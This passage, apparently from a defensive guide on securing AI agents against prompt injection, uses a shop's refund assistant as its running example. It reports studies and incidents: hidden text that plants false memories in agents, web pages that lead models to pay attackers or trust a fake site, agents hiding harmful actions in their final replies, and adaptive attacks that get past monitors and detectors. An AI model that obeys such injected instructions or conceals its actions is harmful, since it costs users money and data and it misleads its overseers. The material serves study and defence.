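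How long such a memory lasts is less certain. Zhang and colleagues checked its effect in one later session and did not measure whether it faded over weeks of use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later. That is plausible, since a file normally stays the same until something changes it. But agents also revise and condense their memories, which could remove a false entry or make it harder to trace.

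Existing defences did not reliably stop the attack. A detector that inspected incoming emails missed 91.6% of the hostile ones. A model trained with Meta-SecAlign still saved 49.1% of the false memories. A monitor that reviewed the agent's whole run missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software.

Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done was better at exposing the attack. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the share of fully successful attacks fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and delete the entry.

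Zhang and colleagues said they would report their findings to the agents' developers and the model providers before publication, so the results predate any resulting fixes. They recommend recording where each memory came from, asking the user to confirm sensitive ones, keeping outside content separate from memory, and logging every change. Verifying an email's sender address would not be enough, because an attacker can write from a genuine account.

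### Tools that change after approval

A user who approves a tool has usually seen only its description at the time of approval. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool whose description was harmless when the user approved it but later changed to include instructions for the agent. The approval still applied, although the user had agreed to different text.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* shows how often descriptions change in ordinary use. The company followed 2,517 connectors, which link the two assistants to outside services, for six weeks from mid-May 2026. It found changes in 931 of them (37%), including 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions and 1,686 new tools. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools that could create, edit or delete it. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write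 data rose from 3 to 10. Users rarely received a notice or a new request for consent.

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors these changes. One change every 9 minutes is about 6,700 in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector, so any one customer would see them less often than the figure suggests. Most were probably routine product updates, and the study doesn't identify any as an attack. But a routine update can still invalidate an approval. An administrator who approved a connector because it could only read files needs to know if an update lets it delete them.

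One fix is to pin the version of a tool that the user approved. The application stores a fingerprint of the tool's description, inputs and permissions at approval, and compares it with the current version before each use. If anything differs, the application stops offering the tool until somebody approves the new version. This works well for software that runs on the user's own computer, where the developer can pin the program too. The operator of a remote service can change what the tool does without changing its description, so a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the tool behaves as it did before.

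Asking for approval after every change would also produce many requests. At the average rate in PromptArmor's study, a company with 20 connectors would get more than 50 requests in six weeks, and its staff might stop reading them. The application could instead show what had changed and require approval only when a tool gained an ability, requested new data or began giving the model instructions. ChatGPT introduced a field for instructions to the model during the study, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June.

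Administrators can already make some of these distinctions. According to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, an administrator can set each tool in a Claude connector to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". "Always allow" is reasonable for the courier's tracking tool while it only looks up parcels. If the courier added a way to redirect them, the shop should have to choose the setting again.

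### Messages between agents

When one agent passes work to another, the second may receive a stranger's request as if it were a colleague's instruction. Suppose the shop splits its assistant into one agent that reads tickets and another that issues refunds. The first reads the stranger's ticket and writes, "Refund order 1182; the kettle is from a recalled batch." If the software delivers that message in the user role, the refund agent receives what looks like an ordinary request, with nothing to show that it came from a ticket. Linked agents that each use CaMeL can lose a label in the same way.

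Anthropic's constitution recommends that a model treat another agent's instructions as information. This is a sensible default, but the refund agent still has to act on some of the messages it receives. The software should therefore attach to each message both the labels of everything the sending agent had read and the limits of the employee's original request. The refund agent could then use the message to prepare a refund, and the payment system could check whether an employee had authorised it.

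Agents can also pass text to each other through files they load in every session. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed text spreading this way. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to almost nothing. Such a warning is easy to add and worth including, though McCauley and colleagues found that similar warnings help some models far more than others. If a model ignored the warning, the software could still check a label on the file.

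A developer may not know that another model is involved. The Next Web reports that roughly two in five Claude connectors call other AI services, and a search through Zoom's connector may go to any of ten outside AI providers. The shop can't see everything such a service has read, so it should label the result untrusted even if it trusts the company that runs the connector.

### Rules for stored text

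The stranger's batch number could mislead the assistant because the note recorded a claim and nothing about where it came from. Three rules would prevent this:

- **Keep the source and date with the text.** The source shows who could have written the claim, and the date shows whether it may be out of date.
- **Give derived text the lowest label of anything that went into it.** A note based on the wiki's refund page and a customer's ticket is untrusted, because the ticket is.
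- **Make approvals expire.** An approval should cover particular text for a particular purpose, and end on a set date or when the text or its source changes.

Under these rules, the software would store the note like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | A customer says the shop refunds kettles from batch 7731 without waiting for a return |
| Source | Ticket 2094, emailed from outside the shop |
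| Also used | The wiki's refund page, version of 2 March |
| Saved | 3 March, by the assistant |
| Label | Untrusted |
| Permitted use | Inform |
| Approval | None |
| Delete after | 3 April |

The new wording helps a model or an employee read the note correctly, but the software should enforce the label stored in the separate field. The assistant must not be able to edit that field, because instructions in a later ticket could cause it to mark the note as trusted.

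If another ticket mentions batch 7731, the assistant can use the note as a reason to look up the shop's recall notice. If the notice lists the batch, an employee can endorse the note for refunds on those kettles until the recall ends. If somebody edits the notice or rewrites the note, the endorsement lapses and the employee has to check again. If the notice doesn't list the batch, the employee deletes the note, and the software uses the ticket number to find anything else the assistant derived from it.

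Under the lowest-label rule, one customer's claim would make the assistant's whole weekly summary of its notes untrusted, including the parts that came from staff. The shop can avoid this by summarizing notes from staff and notes from customers separately.

Even a trusted note can go out of date. If the assistant had saved the 30-day refund window from the developer's instructions, the note would have kept its trusted label after the shop cut the window to 14 days. For rules like this, the shop should store a link to the current rule and have the assistant read the rule each time it's needed. If an instruction came from a manager who has since left, somebody who still has the authority to give that instruction should decide whether it applies.

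## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted text

A label protects the shop only when software checks it and then blocks or delays an action it would otherwise allow. For example, marking a ticket untrusted does not help if the refund tool issues the refund anyway.

The software has to do this even when a ticket has already misled the model. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates the model's mistake from the harm it does. Suppose the model makes a request *q*, and *I* is the set of requests that its task authorises. Then:

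- *C* = 1 if *q* is outside *I*, meaning that something has compromised the model;
- *H* = 1 if *C* = 1 and the software also carries out *q*, meaning that the mistake has done harm.

Better training makes *C* = 1 less common, while a limit in the software can prevent *H* = 1 even if the model remains as easy to mislead. When an employee asks for a summary of a ticket and the model requests a refund instead, *C* is 1, but *H* is 0 if the payment system refuses the request. If the employee asks for the refund because a customer lied, both *C* and *H* are 0.

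Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested an agent using a small Llama model. In 120 attacked runs, the agent proposed an unsafe action 58 times. It carried one out in 52 runs when nothing stopped it, and in 6 when a monitor could block actions. The monitor also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

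OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive that worker, so the employer's systems limit how much any customer can get back. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would be placed on a person in the same job and applying them to the agent.

Several published rules limit what an agent may do after reading untrusted text, and they conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that the kettle from order 1182 arrived broken and asks for £40 back, which is within the shop's £50 refund cap. An employee opens the ticket and tells the agent to "deal with this ticket".

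### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when an agent processes text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's. If the context contains text from several people, the agent keeps only the permissions they all have.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) connects this approach with Biba's integrity model, a set of rules from the 1970s for protecting data against improper changes. In one version of that model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. Similarly, an agent that has read untrusted text would no longer be allowed to authorise important actions.

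Under this rule, an agent that has read untrusted text may do only what the text's writer could already do. The rule covers theft, payments and deletions, but it works only if the software can identify the writer. It also needs to cover information the agent has already read. If another customer's record is in the context when a support ticket arrives, removing the lookup tool is too late to protect that record, so the software has to restrict outgoing messages as well.

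The rule forbids a lot of useful work. A customer may request a refund but not approve one, so the assistant can't issue the £40. Since anyone could have sent the email, the assistant couldn't even look up order 1182 under a strict reading of the rule.

Such limits reduce usefulness even more for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, which usually shows trusted and untrusted content together. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), treating the whole screen as untrusted would make such an agent useless. The paper proposes a system that starts with everything hidden and reveals only the parts it can identify as trusted. If the system fails to recognise a trusted part, the agent misses some information, but no attacker's text gets through.

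### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other rules restrict which abilities an agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

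EchoLeak and the attack on GitHub's MCP server both required an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route for sending data out, but people who combine tools from different suppliers have no vendor to do this for them. These routes are also easy to overlook, since even a displayed link can leak data if the user clicks it.

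To close the channel, the shop would have to let the assistant send email only to the address in the customer's record, and limit each session to the record of the customer whose ticket the employee opened. The email restriction wouldn't be enough by itself, because the attacker may be a genuine customer. A hidden instruction could have the assistant look up other people's records and send them to the attacker's own registered address. With both restrictions, the assistant could still reply to the customer, but it couldn't compare orders from different customers or forward details to the courier.

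Even then, the trifecta covers only data theft. A refund reveals no data, so an agent could follow the rule and still refund a dishonest customer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

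An agent that needs A, B and C within a single context must have supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant with A and B asks the user to confirm every booking. A research assistant with A and C browses in an isolated environment (a sandbox) without the user's logins. An internal coding agent with B and C reads only material from authors that a filter allows.

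An agent can also change pairs during a session. It might browse the web with A and C, then gain access to internal systems after the software has permanently switched off the agent's outside communication.

In *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes an agent makes as well as data leaks. Soon afterwards, posting as simonw, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (being able to change things) as safe, although an agent with both may do harm without any private data.

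How serious this is depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If the shop's payment system doesn't count, an assistant that reads tickets and issues refunds has only A and C, and needs no supervision. Meta seems to intend the stricter reading, since its email example describes an agent with only A and C as one without access to any sensitive data or systems, such as an agent in a test environment. On that reading, the refund assistant has all three properties and must wait for approval before issuing a refund. Willison's objection still applies to changes to systems that nobody thought to label sensitive.

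Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, and it can fail if a user approves an action without reading the warning. It also works poorly for background agents, because nobody is there to approve their actions.

### Fixing the agent's choices in advance

The rules so far take abilities away from an agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six design patterns that let an agent keep some of those abilities. Their guiding principle is that untrusted input must be unable to trigger any consequential action after the agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so the patterns are for agents with a defined job.

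In the **action-selector** pattern, the model turns a request into a choice from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. An attacker can influence the choice but can't add to the list. The developer has to foresee every useful action, and each one must be safe for anyone to trigger.

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and email the manager. A hostile calendar entry can change the body of that email but can't add another step. Hostile text can also change other details of a planned step, as the edited meeting notes did with Bob's address.

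In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Software or another model then combines the answers. A hostile document can cause its own misclassification, but it can't affect how the agent treats the others.

In **context-minimisation**, the software removes text from the context once the model has extracted what it needs. For example, a customer asking for a car quote might add an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes the reply. Any hostile content that gets into the query can still have an effect.

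The other two patterns are the dual-LLM design and its extension in which the model writes a program, as in CaMeL.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten applications, including a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers customers' questions, files returns and cancels orders. They consider hidden instructions in the company's reference material unlikely as long as that material excludes product reviews. A customer might try to return someone else's order, but the retailer can prevent this by requiring a login or limiting the session to that customer's data. The remaining risks come from the customer's own message. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting in text that leaks the customer's data through a link, or someone might get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

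They compare three designs:

- A classifier refuses messages that aren't about furniture. It makes one decision about the whole message, so an attacker can put a hostile request beside a genuine question.
- An action-selector accepts only messages that closely resemble an approved request. It will refuse honest requests that the developers didn't foresee. An attacker may get a message matched to the wrong request, but every request on the list is presumably safe to carry out.
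- Context-minimisation deletes the customer's message before the model writes up the result, so the message can't tell the model to add a malicious link.

These comparisons are reasoned arguments and have not been tested with attacks. The argument for the action-selector is convincing because it holds however the model behaves, though it depends on which actions are on the list. "Cancel my order" is safe for a logged-in customer, but "Issue a refund" would be unsafe in the shop because the session belongs to an employee and the ticket may come from anyone.

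### One refund under each rule

For the broken kettle, the rules produce these results:

| Rule | What happens to the £40 refund | What a hidden instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drop to the sender's privileges | The assistant files a request, and the employee issues the refund separately | Mislead the employee through the wording of the request |
| Avoid the trifecta, with one customer's record per session and replies only to that customer | The assistant issues it | Obtain refunds on that customer's orders, each up to the cap |
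| Rule of Two, counting payments as sensitive | The assistant prepares it and waits for approval | Obtain a refund if the employee approves without checking |
| Action-selector | The assistant opens a refund form, which is on the list | Open the wrong form |
| Plan-then-execute | The assistant can't plan it, because "deal with this ticket" names no refund | Change the text of a planned reply |
| Context-minimisation alone | The assistant issues it if the extracted details meet the shop's rules | Supply false details |

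The result can depend on how the employee words the request. If the employee types "refund £40 on order 1182 and tell the customer", a fixed plan can include the payment, because the employee chose the order and the amount. The privilege rule would still block the payment if the ticket were already in the context, even though neither choice came from the ticket. The employee would have to start a new session without the ticket.

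None of the rules establishes whether the kettle arrived broken, so the shop's payment system should also limit losses, whatever the assistant requests. With a £50 cap on each refund, the shop could still lose £5,000 to 100 false tickets, so it should also cap the daily total and the number of refunds per customer.

I would choose the Rule of Two for this assistant, provided the employee's approval is a real check. The trifecta is a good test for leaks, but it isn't enough alone because the shop could also lose money.

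### How well people check

There is strong evidence that people approve too many permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of them. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, which replaced the prompt for one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

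The testers worked in a test environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't work, but points out that the check still missed 11%. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The automated check is a model-based classifier, so it doesn't give the firm limit that a refund cap does.

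Poor approval prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control across 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents.

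Asking users about larger decisions may help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that they were reading the plans.

### What an approval screen should show

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of the screen matters. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the right auditor a file that looked approved but was built from the raw invoices.

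Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

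Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen the difference is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with the two most detailed screens, approving 7 of 30 unsafe actions on each.

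Even with the best screen, volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half the actions they saw were unsafe on average. An employee who sees one bad refund in several hundred may be less alert. A wrong statement of consequences could also make things worse, so Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the recorded events behind it and show any gaps in the evidence.

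Besides the order and the amount, the shop's screen should show the card that will receive the money and what the employee originally asked for. It should also state that the only evidence of damage is the customer's own claim, and list any earlier refunds to the same customer. The software should take these details from its own records rather than from a summary by the assistant, because the assistant has read the ticket and an instruction hidden there could influence what it writes.

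OpenAI uses a similar approach for data sent to third parties. When ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation, the software either shows the user the exact information and prompts them to confirm, or blocks the transfer.

### Tying approval to one action

A careful decision is wasted if the assistant can change the refund afterwards. The approval must cover the exact tool call, and the software must ask again if any detail changes.

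When a customer has to authenticate an online payment, European payment law already requires the bank's authentication code to match the amount and payee the customer agreed to. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, changing either one invalidates the code. The British version, in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, also requires the customer to know the amount and payee before the payment goes ahead.

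The shop can use the same arrangement. When the employee approves the refund, the payment system creates a single-use code for £40, order 1182 and the card that paid for it. The assistant can submit the refund with that code but can't create a code itself. If a hidden instruction leads it to change the amount to £50 or substitute another order, the payment system rejects the refund. It also rejects a second attempt with the same code, so a retry after a network error can't pay the customer twice.

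## Testing whether the trust assumptions hold

The shop expects its payment system to reject a refund if the amount has changed since an employee approved it. To find out whether it does, a tester has to change an approved amount and submit the refund. The inventory depends on many similar expectations, and a tester can check each one.

### From the input list to a test plan

The shop should authorise the tests in writing, naming who will run them, which systems the testers may touch and when they must stop. The testers should work on a copy of the support system with invented customers, the payment company's test mode and email addresses that the shop owns. The courier owns the tracking tool, so unless it agrees to the tests, the testers should replace the tool with a small program that returns prepared answers.

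They can then rewrite each entry in the inventory as a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, "Tickets are untrusted" only states which label the shop chose, so no test can disprove it. They could rewrite it as "The assistant never tags an order because a ticket asked it to", and a tester would be able to see if the assistant did so.

To make a failure visible, the tester plants a harmless marker and looks for its effect. The marker might be an invented reference number that appears nowhere else in the system, or a request to add an order tag that does nothing. The effect should be one that ordinary software records, such as a tag in the test database or an email in a test inbox. The assistant's own account is poor evidence because, as the experiments with false memories showed, an agent that has followed an injection may not mention it.

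| Inventory entry | Claim that could fail | Marker | What the tester checks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text | A ticket can't direct the assistant | A ticket that asks for a meaningless order tag | Whether the tag appears | Model |
| Refund page | The page directs refunds and nothing else | A line in a test copy of the page that asks for the same tag | Whether the tag appears | Model |
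| Refund page | Only staff can edit it | An attempted edit from a customer's account | Whether the page changes | Software |
| Error messages | A customer's words keep their label when an error repeats them | An invented reference in the order number box | The label on the error | Software |
| Saved notes | A note gets the lowest label of its sources | An invented reference in a ticket, which a script then saves as a note | The label stored with the note | Software |
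| Staff tickets | Only a staff login makes a ticket trusted | An email from a test address, signed with the manager's name | The ticket's label | Software |
| Employee's approval | It covers one amount, order and card | A £41 refund that uses the code for £40 | Whether the test system pays | Software |

A ticket containing a plain request, with no attempt at persuasion, is enough for a first test. If the assistant obeys the request, the shop has found a serious fault. An inventory entry with no test is an unchecked assumption. The shop should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or gives someone new write access.

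### Testing the model and the software separately

The payment system's rules should hold whatever the model outputs, so the shop should test them without the model. A short script can make the tool calls that a completely compromised model might make, such as a refund to the wrong card. If any of those refunds goes through, the payment system has a bug.

Some rules have few enough input combinations to test them all. The email tool's decision depends on the recipient's label, the content's label and whether the recipient may read the customer's record. Each label has four possible values and the last condition is either true or false, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. The tool should allow 12 and block 20, and a script can try them all in seconds. This tests only the tool's decision, so the shop still needs to test whether the software attached the right labels. It also needs to look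 for other ways data could leave, since in EchoLeak the data left through the address of an image.

Testing everything through the model could hide a fault in the software. A well-behaved model might never request a bad refund, so a broken payment check would pass every test and then fail when a ticket misled the model. Counting only lost money would hide a fault in the model. If the payment system blocks every bad refund, nobody will notice that the model follows instructions in half the tickets it reads. The testers should therefore count the model's requests as well as the completed payments.

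A model may respond differently to the same ticket each time, so testers have to repeat each test and report how often the assistant adds the tag. For comparison, they also need to check that the assistant doesn't add the tag when the ticket doesn't mention it, and that it does when an employee asks for it. If the assistant can't add a tag for an employee, its failure to add one for a customer isn't evidence that it treats tickets as untrusted.

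It also helps to change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, describes an adaptive method for isolating single variables, drawn from a study of 14 models. The shop could do this by sending the model the same ticket in a tool message and then in a user message. If everything else stayed the same, a consistent difference over many runs would show the effect of the role.

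### AgentDojo and its three measures

Before testing its own system, the shop can use a public benchmark to compare models. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe the one on which researchers later tested FIDES, CaMeL and Randori. It simulates four settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) with 74 tools between them. Each setting has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, which are things an attacker might want. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives the number of security cases:

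40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, each setting starts with invented emails, files or transactions. Some contain a placeholder for the attack text, located where an outsider could plausibly write and where the agent will read during its task. As the agent works, its tool calls change the simulated mailbox or bank account. When it finishes, one short program checks whether it completed the user's task and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

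They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The last two need not add up to 100%, because an agent may do neither task. An agent that refused all work would be useless but have an attack success rate of zero, so a reader needs all three figures. A weak model can also look secure because it tries the attacker's task and fails. This is probably why the more capable models of 2024 were generally easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also runs the injection tasks as ordinary user requests,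 which shows whether an agent can do them at all.

AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and according to *StepGuard* (2026) it includes helpful instructions from third parties. That makes it a better match for the shop, whose assistant has to follow the refund page while ignoring instructions in tickets.

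### Why fixed attacks mislead

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular one. Many later studies still tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show that such tests can be misleading. They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using methods that adapted to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

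| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that uses a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

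Of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, while the other ten address prompt injection. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign let through 2%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of the selected scenarios, and at least one human participant succeeded in each of them. The human result therefore doesn't show what a typical person could do.

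These percentages show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence about new ones, but they don't predict how often a product will fail. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They accept that detectors still stop unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences depend on how some model behaves, so the results aren't evidence against limits that software enforces by itself, such as a refund cap.

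The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, and these succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the application.

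Holding tasks back is important because attackers can overfit too. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition between automated attackers, with 10 public scenarios and a private set of 21. One team, which had built separate attacks for the types of scenario it recognised, fell at least 13 places between the public and private rankings, while another, which had used a general approach, rose at least 13. A shop that reuses one set of test tickets for months could likewise overfit its defence by gradually adjusting its prompt until the attacks in those tickets fail.

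CAISI also recommends reporting results separately for each attacker goal. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. For the shop, a 5% rate of unwanted order tags is very different from a 5% rate of leaked customer records, but an average would combine them.

### Results for newer models

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a large public competition with government institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600.

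No model withstood every attack, and even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. For each model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. The correlation between a model's capability and the attackers' success rate was weakly negative and not statistically significant, and the model's family seemed to make more difference.

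In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its final reply. This is a sensible way to measure attacks that users won't notice, but it leaves out harmful actions that the agent discloses. When only the action counted, the most resistant models failed between 1% and 3% of the time. The shop loses the same £40 whether or not the assistant mentions the refund, so the shop's tests should count both cases.

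Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas real attackers usually know less. The rates aren't a strict upper bound, though, because they average over people of very different skill. A few strong participants contributed a large share of the successes, and a determined expert could well exceed the average.

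The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same one-way pattern. A test set of attacks that worked on weak models may therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is.

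Attack success rates depend on the test, so different rates for the same model can all be correct. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the competition and on 2.5% of the replayed attacks. On another Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack and 63% when the attacker had 100 attempts.

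Later models have done better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again. Together with the rates of 0.3% and zero that Anthropic measured in its browser extension, these results are good evidence of progress. But they cover only particular attackers, and a first-place ranking alone doesn't show how often the model failed.

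The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an injection test by Gray Swan, which collected 85 records of agents working on coding and personal tasks and chose injection points that any outsider could reasonably reach. Gray Swan replayed each record up to the injection point on the Beam model, using an attack written by its own attacking agent, Shade. An attack succeeded if the model did what the attacker wanted in its next turn. The report warns against simple comparisons between models, partly because Shade learned its methods against Claude models. Its attacks may work less well on other models, which could make those models look more resistant than they are.

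### Attacks on live websites

Unlike competition entrants, who are rewarded for finding attacks, criminals need attacks that make money. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two sets of websites with instructions hidden from human visitors. One set posed as documentation for a software package and told agents to buy a $3 licence. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the copy as the official site.

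Zscaler, a security company, tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models. It used no real money and set no spending limit. Four models paid for the licence: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also done worst in Gray Swan's competition. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the false site under one set of conditions. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

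The DeBank result concerns accuracy as much as authority. Accuracy is easier to check against a reliable source, such as the shop's recall notice for claims about faulty kettles.

Zscaler ran its tests in a sandbox, though it says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. The websites therefore show that people are trying this, but they do not yet show that an agent in ordinary use has paid. The figure "four models out of 26" is a count of models, not attempts, so it does not mean a 15% attack success rate.

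These attacks were also a less demanding test than those in the competition, because whoever wrote the pages didn't know which agent would visit and couldn't revise the text after each reply. Most models resisted them, which fits the general pattern for fixed attacks. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the attackers chose low prices to stay within agents' spending limits. A tester should therefore try several small refunds as well as one large one, to see whether the daily cap stops them.

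### What a success rate can and can't tell a reviewer

Suppose the shop's testers run 100 trials and the assistant never adds the forbidden tag. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. Statisticians commonly take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03.

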